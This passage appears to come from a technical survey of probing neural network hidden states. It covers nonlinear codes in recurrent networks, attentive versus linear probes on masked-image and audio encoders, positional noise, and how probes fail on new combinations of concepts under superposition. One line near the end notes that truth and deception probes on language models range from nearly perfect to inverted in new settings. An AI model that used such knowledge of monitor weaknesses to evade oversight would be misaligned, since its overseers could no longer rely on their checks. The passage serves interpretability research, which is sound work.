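When h = x₁ + x₂/10, rounding h to the nearest whole number gives x₁, and subtracting x₁ from h and multiplying by 10 gives x₂. If the symbols are random, a linear probe reads x₁ with an R² of 0.99 but x₂ with an R² of only 0.01. No single cut-off on h can detect x₂ = 1, because x₂ = 1 gives h values of −0.9, 0.1 and 1.1, and other values of x₂ give values in between.

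In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a nonlinear code in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single hidden state. The networks had to memorize up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of every size tested got 95% to 100% of sequences exactly right.

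The researchers tested three possible codes by changing symbols in the final hidden state and checking whether the network then output the altered sequence. In the first code, each position in the sequence has its own subspace, and in the second, each pair of neighbouring symbols does. For both, they trained a rotation to find the subspaces, so the subspaces didn't have to line up with the coordinate axes. In the third, which they call an "onion" code, a symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol appears, and the size of the vector indicates the symbol's position. The table gives the share of successful changes.

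| Size of hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Only the onion code explains how the two smallest networks store symbols. Giving every symbol at every position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions, whereas an onion code needs 30. The largest networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. Changes based on the onion code also worked in those networks, so successful changes based on one code don't rule out another.

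Neither a linear probe nor an ordinary neural-network probe could decode the whole sequence at once from the 64-number hidden states. A probe designed to find one symbol, subtract it and then look for the next decoded the sequence almost perfectly. The network itself works this way. Each symbol it outputs becomes its next input, which helps it remove that symbol from the hidden state. Networks of the same size without this feedback learned codes that ordinary probes could decode, so the effect depends on the feedback as well as the small hidden state. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models could develop similar codes, but they tested only small recurrent networks on this one task.

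Size can also encode a yes/no concept. One small text classifier, made as a puzzle for people learning to interpret networks, takes vectors from a standard sentence encoder and detects eight properties of a text, such as whether it mentions food or a country. Linear probes on a hidden layer with 64 coordinates detect seven of the properties with an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe's AUC is 0.49, no better than chance, while a small neural network reaches 0.99.

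The classifier uses a single direction for both food and countries. A simplified version of the code looks like this:

| Projection onto the food direction | Mentions food? | Mentions a country? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | no |
| −1 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |

The sign of the projection encodes food, and its distance from zero encodes countries. Squaring the projection turns the four values into 4, 1, 1 and 4, so one cut-off is enough to detect countries. In the real classifier, the squared projection detects countries with an AUC of 0.98. The two properties are independent in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this result. This network was made as a puzzle, so we can't use it to estimate how often ordinary training produces such a code.

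Some established probes read squared quantities. Lee and Kondor point out that probing for sentence structure requires a quadratic geometry. Hewitt and Manning's probe applies a linear map to the vectors for two words, and the squared distance between the results predicts how many steps apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree.

### Which cases survive a change of labels?

The Othello result suggests that other apparent failures of linear probes may also come from probing for the wrong concept. This explanation is convincing for Othello. The new labels are at least as simple as the old ones, they follow from the rules of the game, and adding the directions changes the model's moves as expected. Anyone who needs a disc's colour can fit one linear probe for black's turns and another for white's.

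Relabelling only partly removes the difficulty of linearly decoding concepts stored on a circle. A linear probe can read the sine and cosine of a day's angle, and it can identify each individual day, but it cannot read the day's number from 0 to 6. The numbers are arguably less natural labels, since they put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a scale although the days are neighbours.

The two size-based codes are harder to reinterpret as linear codes for other concepts. In the puzzle classifier, "country" did not match any simple logical combination of two other properties. Combining it with "food" doesn't produce a linearly stored property either, because "exactly one of food and country" is true at −1 and 2 in the table but false at −2 and 1, and no single threshold separates those pairs. In the smallest recurrent networks, the obvious alternatives to single symbols were pairs of symbols,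 which also had no separate subspaces.

If we allow any relabelling, the reply can't be refuted. We could always define a new concept as whatever a given weighted sum computes, and it would be linear by definition. A new concept needs independent support, such as a simple meaning and a predictable effect on the network's behaviour when researchers change its stored value.

### How common are nonlinear codes in language models?

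Comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes suggest that large gaps are uncommon for the concepts researchers usually test. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the two on 17 concepts in three language models, using the average hidden state of each passage. The nonlinear probe, a neural network, had an AUC at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's for six concepts in the Llama and Gemma models and for five in the Mistral model. The six are frustration, toxicity, deference, the sentiment of film reviews, legal formality and negation. The last two are doubtful because the paper also lists them among the concepts on which the nonlinear probe did worse. Both probes were close to chance on several grammatical concepts, such as contrast and causation, so nonlinear coding doesn't explain those failures. A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the gap of 0.50 for "country" in the puzzle.

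*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looked for the answers to 12 simple tasks in the hidden states of six models. The logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, recovered the answer in 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task. A version that also rescales and shifts each coordinate recovered it in one more, and a small neural network recovered it in another five. Those five answers may be stored nonlinearly, but some may be linear, because both lenses depend on the output layer's directions and a trained linear probe could have looked for others.

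For some concepts, linear probes do as well as nonlinear ones. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that both kinds of probe identified relations such as "above" and "left of" almost perfectly in a small Llama model. This was an easy test, since sentences such as "The cup is above the table" name the relation.

Researchers have found structure with several dimensions in language models both with and without labels. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) used labels to compare many possible shapes, and found circles, lines and clusters for different concepts of time. The shapes were stable across model families and sizes. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) worked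 without labels. They trained autoencoders whose units compute weighted sums of squared projections, so that one unit can respond to a whole curved region. They report that multi-dimensional shapes are highly prevalent in language models, and that units combining several squared projections reconstruct the hidden states better than units with only one.

Individual concepts often remain linearly readable in such shapes, as they do in the circle of days. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that a linear probe would fail on any labelled concept. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method, which examined two dimensions at a time, had missed them.

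## Why do masked-image encoders score badly under linear probes?

Large gaps between linear and nonlinear probes seem to be uncommon in language models, but they are routine in masked-image encoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures. These encoders often score lower under a linear probe than encoders that learn by comparing whole pictures, but they match or overtake them after fine-tuning. Much of the missing accuracy comes back when the probe can select patches. Position signals are strong in masked-image encoders but barely affect a linear probe. Nonlinear coding may account for some of the remaining gap, but the published experiments don't isolate its effect.

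### Filling in patches or comparing pictures

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the best-known encoder of this kind, the masked autoencoder (MAE). Its training repeats these steps:

1. Divide a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches and hide a random 75% of them.
2. Run the encoder on the 49 visible patches.
3. Insert a placeholder vector for each hidden patch, with a code for the patch's position.
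4. Run a second, smaller network, the decoder, on all 196 vectors to predict the hidden pixels.
5. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error on the hidden patches.

Kaiming He and colleagues hid most of each image's patches during training because neighbouring patches are similar. If only a few are missing, a network can fill them in by extending lines and textures, without recognizing any objects. After training, researchers discard the decoder and run the encoder on complete images.

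Encoders such as MoCo v3 and DINO are instead trained to give similar vectors to two randomly altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops. MoCo v3's training also pushes the vectors of different images apart. The loss applies to one vector per image, so the encoder has to gather whatever identifies the image into that vector. MAE's loss applies to individual patches, so it doesn't require the encoder to summarize the image in one vector.

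Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two approaches on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Both encoders were ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers and about 304 million parameters.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6% | 84.1% |

MAE was 1.8 points behind under the linear probe and 1.8 points ahead after fine-tuning. The same architecture trained only on the labels reached 82.6%. He and colleagues found that linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy were largely uncorrelated across different versions of MAE.

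### Averaging can hide what one patch contains

An ordinary linear probe needs a single vector for the whole picture. Researchers usually average the patch vectors or use the class token, an additional vector that the encoder computes alongside the patches. DINO's loss trains the class token to summarize the picture, but MAE's loss doesn't apply to its class token, which He and colleagues included only to match the standard architecture. For a medium-sized MAE encoder, *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* reports 67.7% accuracy with the class token and 66.7% with the average.

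Averaging patch vectors can lose information about individual patches. Suppose a picture has four patches, and one coordinate of each patch vector measures how dog-like that patch is. In picture A, a dog fills one patch, so the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Picture B shows a shaggy carpet, and all four values are 0.25. The average is 0.25 for both. If the other coordinates also have equal averages, no probe on the averaged vector, even a nonlinear one, can tell the pictures apart.

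An attentive probe avoids this by learning which patches to read. Let h₁ to h_N be the patch vectors. The version in *Attention, Please!* works as follows:

1. The probe has several learned vectors, called queries. For each query u, it computes a score u·hₙ for every patch.
2. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

   aₙ = exp(u·hₙ) / Σₘ exp(u·hₘ).

3. The probe averages the patch vectors using these weights and multiplies the result by a learned matrix W:

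   y = W Σₙ aₙhₙ.

4. It joins the results from all queries into one vector and applies a linear classifier.

Training fits the queries, matrices and classifier together, while the encoder stays frozen. In the example, a query with a weight of 10 on the dog coordinate gives the patches of picture A scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0. Almost all the attention goes to the dog's patch, so the weighted average is about 1. The carpet's patches all get the same score, so its weighted average is still 0.25.

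If every query is zero, all patches get equal attention weight and the attentive probe becomes a linear probe on the average patch vector. Otherwise it isn't linear, because the attention weights depend on the hidden states. A linear probe on the concatenated patch vectors would not be a good substitute, because each of its weights would apply to one fixed position, and it would have to learn to detect a dog separately in each of the 196 positions.

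### How much does attention recover?

*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) also compares linear and attentive probes. Its attentive probe has a small neural network between the attention step and the classifier, so the gains could come from the attention or from the network. The table gives ImageNet accuracies with the linear probe, then with the attentive probe. ViT-S and ViT-B are smaller versions of ViT-L, with about 22 and 87 million parameters.

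| Encoder | What it learns from | *Attention, Please!* | Lowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-S | masked pixels | 47.4 → 64.6 | 49.8 → 66.4 |
| MAE, ViT-B | masked pixels | 67.7 → 75.6 | 67.2 → 76.0 |
| MAE, ViT-L | masked pixels | 76.0 → 79.3 | 75.5 → 79.5 |
| SimMIM, ViT-B | masked pixels | 51.5 → 65.1 | – |
| I-JEPA, ViT-B | masked hidden states | – | 67.0 → 72.4 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-B | masked hidden states | – | 62.2 → 73.7 |
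| DINO, ViT-B | whole pictures | 77.3 → 77.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | whole pictures | – | 76.2 → 77.3 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | both | 78.7 → 79.2 | 78.8 → 79.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | pictures with captions | 82.3 → 83.4 | – |

Attention adds 3 to 17 points for the masked encoders in the table, with the largest gains for small MAE encoders, and about one point or less for the others. The largest gain in *Attention, Please!* was for DiT, an image generator that learns by removing noise and whose training also doesn't require a summary of the picture. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 57.0%.

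Replacing a linear probe with an attentive one can reverse the ranking of two encoders. On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs for telling species apart, Lowe and colleagues' linear probes scored 43.3% on MAE and 63.7% on DINO, both ViT-B. With attentive probes, the scores were 70.7% and 70.1%. Someone who ran only the linear probe would have concluded that MAE's features contained far less information about species than DINO's.

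Could these gains come from a more flexible probe rather than from better pooling? *Attention, Please!* contains several useful controls on the ViT-B version of MAE:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average, linear classifier | 66.7% |
| Plain average, learned matrix, linear classifier | 68.0% |
| One query, no learned matrix, linear classifier | 71.7% |
| 12 queries with learned matrices | 75.1% |
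| 32 queries with learned matrices | 75.6% |
| Attention followed by a nonlinear network | 74.1% |

The third probe has only 769 more parameters than an ordinary linear probe, which has 769,000. It still applies a linear classifier to an average of the patch vectors, but the average is weighted, and accuracy is 5 points higher. Multiplying the plain average by an extra matrix before classifying it raises accuracy by only 1.3 points. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so this gain must come from how training went. The probe in the last row, designed for the video encoder V-JEPA, does slightly worse than the probes with 12 and 32 queries, which have no nonlinear network. This suggests that the nonlinear network in Lowe and colleagues' probe isn't what makes it work.

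Replacing an individual query's attention with equal weights reduced accuracy most when that query had focused on the labelled object. Overall, attention closed about half the gap between a linear probe and full fine-tuning on this encoder.

Class information seems to be present well before the layers where a linear probe can read it. Halfway through this encoder, the linear probe scored 45.8% and the attentive probe 69.6%. By the last layer, the linear score had risen by about 22 points and the attentive score by only 6. The second half of the encoder therefore seems to add less class information than the linear scores imply.

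### Bird calls

An audio encoder shows a much larger effect. In *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?*, Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) trained Bird-MAE on spectrograms of about 1.7 million bird vocalizations. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound's frequencies over time. As in MAE, they hid 75% of the patches in each five-second spectrogram. They then tested several probes on recordings from the High Sierra Nevada, with labels for 21 classes, and scored each probe by its average precision, averaged over the classes.

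| Method, ViT-L encoder | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the averaged patches | 13.3% |
| Small neural network on the averaged patches | 15.2% |
| Attentive probe | 47.8% |
| Prototypical probe | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole encoder | 55.3% |

The prototypical probe learns 20 vectors for each class. It compares each vector with every patch, keeps only that vector's highest similarity, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the 20 results.

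In the second row, a neural network reading the averaged vector added only 2 points, while reading the patches separately added more than 30. If the averaged vector contained the species in a nonlinear form, the network should have recovered much of it. A bird call occupies a small part of a spectrogram, so averaging mixes it with a lot of background. Averaging may also have worked worse here than it would on recordings like those in training, because recordists pointed their microphones at particular birds for the training set, while the test microphones picked up sound from all directions.

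Rauch and colleagues also tried the prototypical probe on an encoder trained with SimCLR, a method that compares whole inputs. The prototypical probe beat the linear probe on only two of eight sets of recordings. That encoder also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but the result matches the pattern for images.

### Vision-language and video models

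Vision-language models pass an image encoder's patch vectors, called visual tokens, to a language model that can attend to each one separately. Work from 2026 on a method called Decoder-as-a-Probe documented cases where the full model answered at least 93% of questions correctly, while probes on the averaged visual tokens reached at most 67%. Unless the model could work out the answers from the questions alone, the visual tokens must have contained the necessary information. Averaging is an obvious possible cause of the gap, but a language model is also far more flexible than a probe, so the gap alone can't show how much averaging contributed.

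The same uncertainty applies to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by predicting the hidden states of masked regions. Assran and colleagues (2025) reported that an attentive probe on it correctly classified 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing movements. Their main results come from attentive probes and include no linear scores. Attentive probes in this line of work contain nonlinear layers as well as attention, so this result shows that the encoder's outputs contain information about movement, but not that a linear probe could read it.

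### Does position drown out the content?

Masked training encourages an encoder to represent position, since the correct prediction for a missing patch depends on where the patch belongs. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* examined the principal components of patch vectors in several encoders. In the masked encoders, some of the highest-variance components changed steadily from left to right or from top to bottom, whatever the picture showed. The paper found no such pattern in DINO or in DeiT3, an encoder trained on labels.

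The paper measures this with a semantic-invariance score, which compares a component's behaviour on photographs and on synthetic noise. At patch position n, let Pₙ be the share of photographs on which the component is positive, and Qₙ the share of noise images. The score is the average over all positions of

2[PₙQₙ + (1 − Pₙ)(1 − Qₙ)] / [√(Pₙ² + (1 − Pₙ)²) + √(Qₙ² + (1 − Qₙ)²)].

A component scores 1 if its sign depends only on position, for example if it is always positive in the left half of an image and always negative in the right half. It scores 0 if it is positive on every photograph and negative on all noise, and about 0.71 if it is positive half the time at every position on both kinds of image. Every masked encoder in the paper had at least two components above 0.75, and no other encoder had any. Because 0.75 isn't far above 0.71, the highest scores are better evidence than those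 just above the cut-off.

The paper's correction method, SOAP, shrinks the high-scoring components. If V is the matrix of principal components and W is a diagonal matrix of weights, the corrected patch vector is

ẑ = (I − VWVᵀ)z.

SOAP gives each component above the cut-off a weight no larger than its score, and the others a weight of almost zero. The weight sets how much a component shrinks, and a weight of 0.9 shrinks it to a tenth of its original size. SOAP needs no labels and no training beyond computing the components.

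This correction should make no difference to a full linear probe. As long as all the weights are below 1, the matrix I − VWVᵀ is invertible, and a refitted probe can undo any invertible linear map. Averaging also removes most of the positional signal before it reaches the probe. If a component is positive on the left and negative on the right in the same way for every picture, its average is the same for every picture, and the probe's constant b can cancel it.

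The linear-probe results match this prediction. Across seven encoders, SOAP changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.08 points. MAE's accuracy went from 50.60% to 50.63%. DINO's accuracy changed by 0.03 points even though SOAP doesn't change its hidden states, so changes of this size are probably noise from training the probe. Scores for attentive probes changed by at most 0.10 points, as did scores for linear probes that label image regions, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

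SOAP helped more with methods that learn no weights. Nearest-neighbour classification finds the training patches most similar to a new patch and copies their labels. Similarity depends on every component, so two unrelated patches can seem alike because both come from the top left corner. The table gives results for classifying whole images and for labelling their regions.

| Encoder | Picture class, accuracy | Regions, overlap with the true regions |
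|---|---|---|
| MAE | 59.3 → 60.6 | 11.9 → 12.7 |
| CAPI | 70.8 → 71.3 | 31.4 → 31.6 |
| I-JEPA | 75.7 → 75.9 | 21.0 → 21.3 |
| DINOv2 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 40.3 → 40.8 |
| DINO | 66.1, unchanged | 21.2, unchanged |

The paper's most striking gains are in separating the main object from its background without labels. With SOAP and a new rule for deciding which part of the picture is the object, the overlap with the true object for CAPI, a masked encoder, rose from 66.1% to 78.1% on one dataset. With the original rule, SOAP raised the overlap only to 68.0%, so most of the improvement came from the new rule.

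Probe scores are also hard to compare between papers. One paper's accuracy for MAE is 50.6%, while *Attention, Please!* reports 66.7% for a linear probe on the averaged patches of an MAE encoder of the same size. The two papers used different optimizers and learning rates, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Is the class information nonlinear?

Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that MAE's hidden states are less linearly separable than MoCo v3's but contain stronger nonlinear features. There is some theoretical reason to expect this. MAE passes its hidden states through a nonlinear decoder before computing the loss, so training doesn't require them to encode information linearly, and the LeJEPA theorem doesn't apply.

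Their main evidence comes from partial fine-tuning, in which researchers train the last few blocks of the encoder together with the classifier and freeze the rest. A block is one transformer layer, which consists of an attention step followed by a small neural network that processes each vector separately.

| Part of MAE's encoder trained on the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5% |
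| The small neural network in the last block | 79.1% |
| The whole last block | 81.0% |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9% |

(These scores are for a version of MAE with default settings, which is slightly weaker than the one compared with MoCo v3 above.)

The second row is the best evidence for nonlinear coding. Training the small network raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Better pooling can't explain this gain, because the classifier takes the class token as input and the frozen attention steps still determine which patches contribute to that token.

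However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because other differences could explain some of the gain. The network has about eight million weights, compared with about one million in the linear classifier, and the researchers trained it on all the ImageNet labels, so it may have learned part of the task itself. It also replaced a network that pretraining had adapted to reconstructing pixels. The training recipes differed too. The linear probe used only simple random crops, while fine-tuning also used techniques such as blending pictures together and ran for up to 200 passes through the data instead of 90. Kaiming He and colleagues found that such techniques generally harm linear probes, so they gave each method a recipe that suited it.

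The gain from 79.1% to 81.0% is even harder to interpret, because training the whole block also changes its attention, so the encoder can gather information from different patches. The gain could come from better pooling, more nonlinear processing or both.

Comparing two encoders under the same procedure avoids some of these problems. MoCo v3 scored higher than MAE under the linear probe but fell behind with one block trained, and was 2.6 points behind with four. The new weights and the recipe were the same for both encoders, so MAE must have had something that training the blocks could use but a linear probe could not. That could still be information in separate patches.

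Properly separating the effects of pooling and nonlinearity would require four probes on the same encoder with the same training recipe: linear and nonlinear classifiers, each with average pooling and with attention pooling. Rauch and colleagues ran three of the four on bird calls and found that pooling mattered far more than nonlinearity. For photographs, *Attention, Please!* shows that attention pooling with a linear classifier recovers a lot of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't test a nonlinear classifier on averaged patches.

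### Which parts of the training matter?

Masked training doesn't always produce hidden states that are so hard to probe. He and colleagues found several design choices that changed MAE's linear-probe accuracy a lot and its fine-tuned accuracy very little:

| Change to MAE | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with 8 blocks instead of 1 | 65.5 → 73.5 | 84.8 → 84.9 |
| Placeholders left out of the encoder's input | 59.6 → 73.5 | 84.2 → 84.9 |

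He and colleagues attribute the effect of decoder depth to the difference between reconstructing pixels and recognizing objects. If the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to specialize in reconstruction. A deeper decoder can take over that work and leave the encoder's output more abstract. Fine-tuning can adapt the last layers to a new task, but a linear probe has to use them as they are. He and colleagues also think that an encoder trained with placeholders for the masked patches may lose accuracy because it has to work without them on complete pictures.

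The prediction target also affects linear-probe scores. Lowe and colleagues' method, Bootleg, masks large blocks of a picture and trains the encoder to predict hidden states instead of pixels. These hidden states come from several depths of a second copy of the encoder, which receives the complete picture and whose weights are a running average of the first one's. The table compares targets for small encoders with the rest of the training recipe held fixed.

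| Target | Linear probe on averaged patches | Attentive probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| Hidden states of the last layer | 56.7% | 68.6% | 11.9 |
| Hidden states of layers 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 67.8% | 74.4% | 6.6 |

Predicting several layers raised both scores and halved the gap between them, so the classes became easier to read overall, especially from an average. Lowe and colleagues argue that early layers keep the targets tied to the picture, while later layers make them more abstract.

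The shape of the hidden regions made an even larger difference. When Lowe and colleagues hid randomly scattered patches, as MAE does, but kept Bootleg's targets, the linear score fell from 67.8% to 32.3% and the attentive score from 74.4% to 54.4%. They attribute the drop to a shortcut. Neighbouring patches have very similar hidden states, so a network can predict a missing state from the patches next to it. Here the attentive probe recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the encoder had learned less about the classes.

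## Does a probe keep working on new combinations and in new settings?

Most of the probe scores so far come from test examples that resemble the training examples. A probe that scores well on these examples can still fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations or in a different kind of text. In simulations of superposition, linear probes lose a lot of accuracy on new combinations. The same may happen in language models, but the matching experiments on language models used only familiar combinations. Researchers have tested truth and deception probes in many new settings, and the results range from nearly perfect to completely inverted.

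### Concepts that usually occur together

Suppose an encoder gives each photograph two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if there is a dog and −1 if there isn't, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second, h₂, is exactly 1 if there is grass and −1 if there isn't. Half of the training photographs contain a dog. Grass appears in 90% of the photographs with a dog and in 10% of the others. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns the score

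2h₁ + 2.2h₂,

which gives grass slightly more weight than the dog. The table compares this probe with one that reads only h₁.

| Test photographs | Logistic regression | h₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 93% | 84% |
| Dogs with grass, or neither | 98% | 84% |
| Dogs without grass, or grass without dogs | 46% | 84% |

A random test split has the same mix as the training set, so logistic regression looks like the better probe. The researcher sees its weakness only by scoring the unusual combinations separately. A stricter test leaves those combinations out of the training set. Grass then predicts the training labels perfectly, and a probe that relied on it alone would misclassify every photograph of a dog without grass.

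More varied training photographs would fix this probe, because the hidden state has a separate coordinate for dogs. Under superposition, the hidden state may not have a separate coordinate for the probe to use.

### New combinations under superposition

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out a case with three concepts in two dimensions. Call them dog, grass and snow, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1, at most two of them active at once. As in the earlier example with three concepts in a plane, let the directions be 120 degrees apart, but make the one for dogs twice as long:

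a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The label is whether z₁ exceeds 0.5. The training photographs show dogs with grass, or grass with snow, but never dogs with snow.

To classify all the training photographs correctly, a probe must ignore grass, since otherwise its cut-off for dogs would shift with the amount of grass. Only one direction in the plane is perpendicular to a₂. If we scale it so that a dog of strength z₁ reads as z₁, the probe computes

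z₁ − z₃/2.

The snow term does no harm in training, where snow never appears with a dog. When a dog does appear in snow, the term lowers the probe's output. For a dog of strength 0.8, the output is 0.8 on any amount of grass, but 0.35 in snow of strength 0.9. If the strengths are uniformly distributed, the probe misses half of the dogs it should detect in snow, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

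The size of the drop depends on the angles. Let φ be the angle from dog to grass and θ the angle from dog to snow on the other side, with φ + θ greater than π. The probe then computes z₁ − rz₃/2, where

r = sin(φ + θ − π) / sin φ.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' formulas simplify to an accuracy of 1 − r/4 if r is at most 1, and 1/2 + 1/(4r) if it is larger. When the directions for grass and snow are nearly opposite, r is close to 0, because a probe unaffected by one is almost unaffected by the other. When the directions for grass and dog are nearly opposite, r can be very large, and accuracy approaches 50%. A nonlinear decoder that identifies which two concepts are active would make no errors in any of these cases.

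### Sparse coding and linear probes on simulated data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then ran larger simulations, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. They drew the strengths of the active concepts uniformly between 0 and 1, then used a random matrix to map each input's strengths to a hidden state with fewer coordinates than concepts. The label was again whether concept 1 exceeded 0.5. In training, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the concept list, while in the test for new combinations it appeared only with concepts from the second half. Every concept still appeared in training, because inputs without concept 1 could contain any of the others.

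The main alternative to the linear probe was sparse coding, which explains each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. If W is the dictionary, with one direction per column, sparse coding looks for the list of strengths s that minimizes

½‖h − Ws‖² + λ‖s‖₁,

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. The researchers used an algorithm called FISTA, which repeats two operations a hundred times or more. It adjusts s to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves every strength towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. An SAE approximates this search with a single forward pass, using weights that it learned from the training combinations. FISTA starts afresh on every input, so given the dictionary, it doesn't matter which combinations appeared in training.

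The researchers compared five approaches, and trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the output of each:

- a linear probe on the hidden states
- SAEs of several kinds
- sparse coding with the true dictionary, which is known only in a simulation
- sparse coding with a dictionary learned from unlabelled hidden states, by alternately estimating the strengths and improving the dictionary
- sparse coding with an SAE's dictionary.

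With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With the true dictionary, sparse coding scored about 0.97. The gap between the learned dictionary and the linear probe was wider in a test with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions. Given at least 1,000 training examples, sparse coding with the learned dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.88, while the linear probe reached 0.68.

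Sparse coding lost its advantage at larger scales. With 5,000 concepts, its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and it did worse than the linear probe. With 1,000 concepts, it beat the probe only when about 10 or fewer were active at once. With the true dictionary, accuracy stayed near 0.97 even with 10,000 concepts, so the hidden states still contained the necessary information and the difficulty was in learning the dictionary.

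SAEs did no better than the linear probe on new combinations. Their dictionaries seem to be the main reason, because running FISTA with an SAE's dictionary barely helped. The forward pass can also fail. In a version of the three-concept example, a larger SAE recovered the training combinations almost perfectly but encoded every example of the new combination as one of the training combinations.

These simulations favour sparse coding, since the hidden states are noiseless sums of fixed directions and the label depends on a single concept. The test is also severe, because it replaces all the concepts that appeared with concept 1 in training, while a new photograph or sentence would usually keep some of them.

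### Language models on familiar combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, whose labels include people's professions, the sentiment of product reviews and news topics. They used two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average test accuracy.

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
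|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding outscored the linear probe by less than 0.2 points on both models. On Pythia, that lead is about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score. On Gemma, sparse coding beat the probe on six of the eight datasets and the SAE on all eight.

The test texts combine concepts in the same ways as the training texts, so these results can't confirm or refute the predicted failure. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. For ordinary text classification, the results give little reason to replace a linear probe.

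### Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

If interference makes new combinations difficult, the angles between concept directions should help predict which combinations will fail. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models' answers, without training any probes.

They first note that nearly parallel concepts can still be read separately, as Garg and colleagues' construction shows, but only with the right probe directions. A network's next layer may use slightly wrong ones. If a direction is off by a vector of length η, the reading can be off by up to η times the length of the hidden state. Two active concepts with directions of length 1 and cosine similarity c produce a hidden state of length √(2 + 2c), which is 1.41 for perpendicular directions and 1.95 for c = 0.9. The same error in the next layer's direction can therefore cause a larger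 error in the reading when the concepts' directions are similar.

To score a combination, Lu and colleagues estimate one or more directions for each of its concepts. For each of these n directions, they sum its absolute cosine similarities to the others and divide by n. The largest result is the combination's interference score. For two directions, the score is half their absolute cosine similarity.

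One experiment used two-step questions, such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?" It used hidden states from the two separate questions, "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell", and included only cases where the model answered both correctly. Llama-3.2-3B was less accurate on combined questions with higher interference scores. When questions with similar scores were grouped, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. The relationship was similarly strong in two larger models from other families.

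Another experiment combined facts with languages. Lu and colleagues compared the hidden state for an English question with the main directions of variation in text from another language. Across three models, including Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting score predicted errors better than the baseline in every language tested, except for Chinese in a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that this model may store facts directly in Chinese because of its bilingual training, so it wouldn't need to combine an English fact with a language.

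The correlation of −0.855 overstates how well the score predicts individual errors, because averaging within groups removes most of the noise. Lu and colleagues also report correlations for single examples in small networks trained on an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". These ranged from −0.07 to −0.28 in networks that had seen 4% or 8% of the possible commands. The method also relies on some testing with combined questions, since the researchers used a tenth of them to choose the layer. The correlations don't prove that interference causes the errors, because similar directions may belong to related concepts that are hard to combine for other reasons.

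### Truth probes and the word "not"

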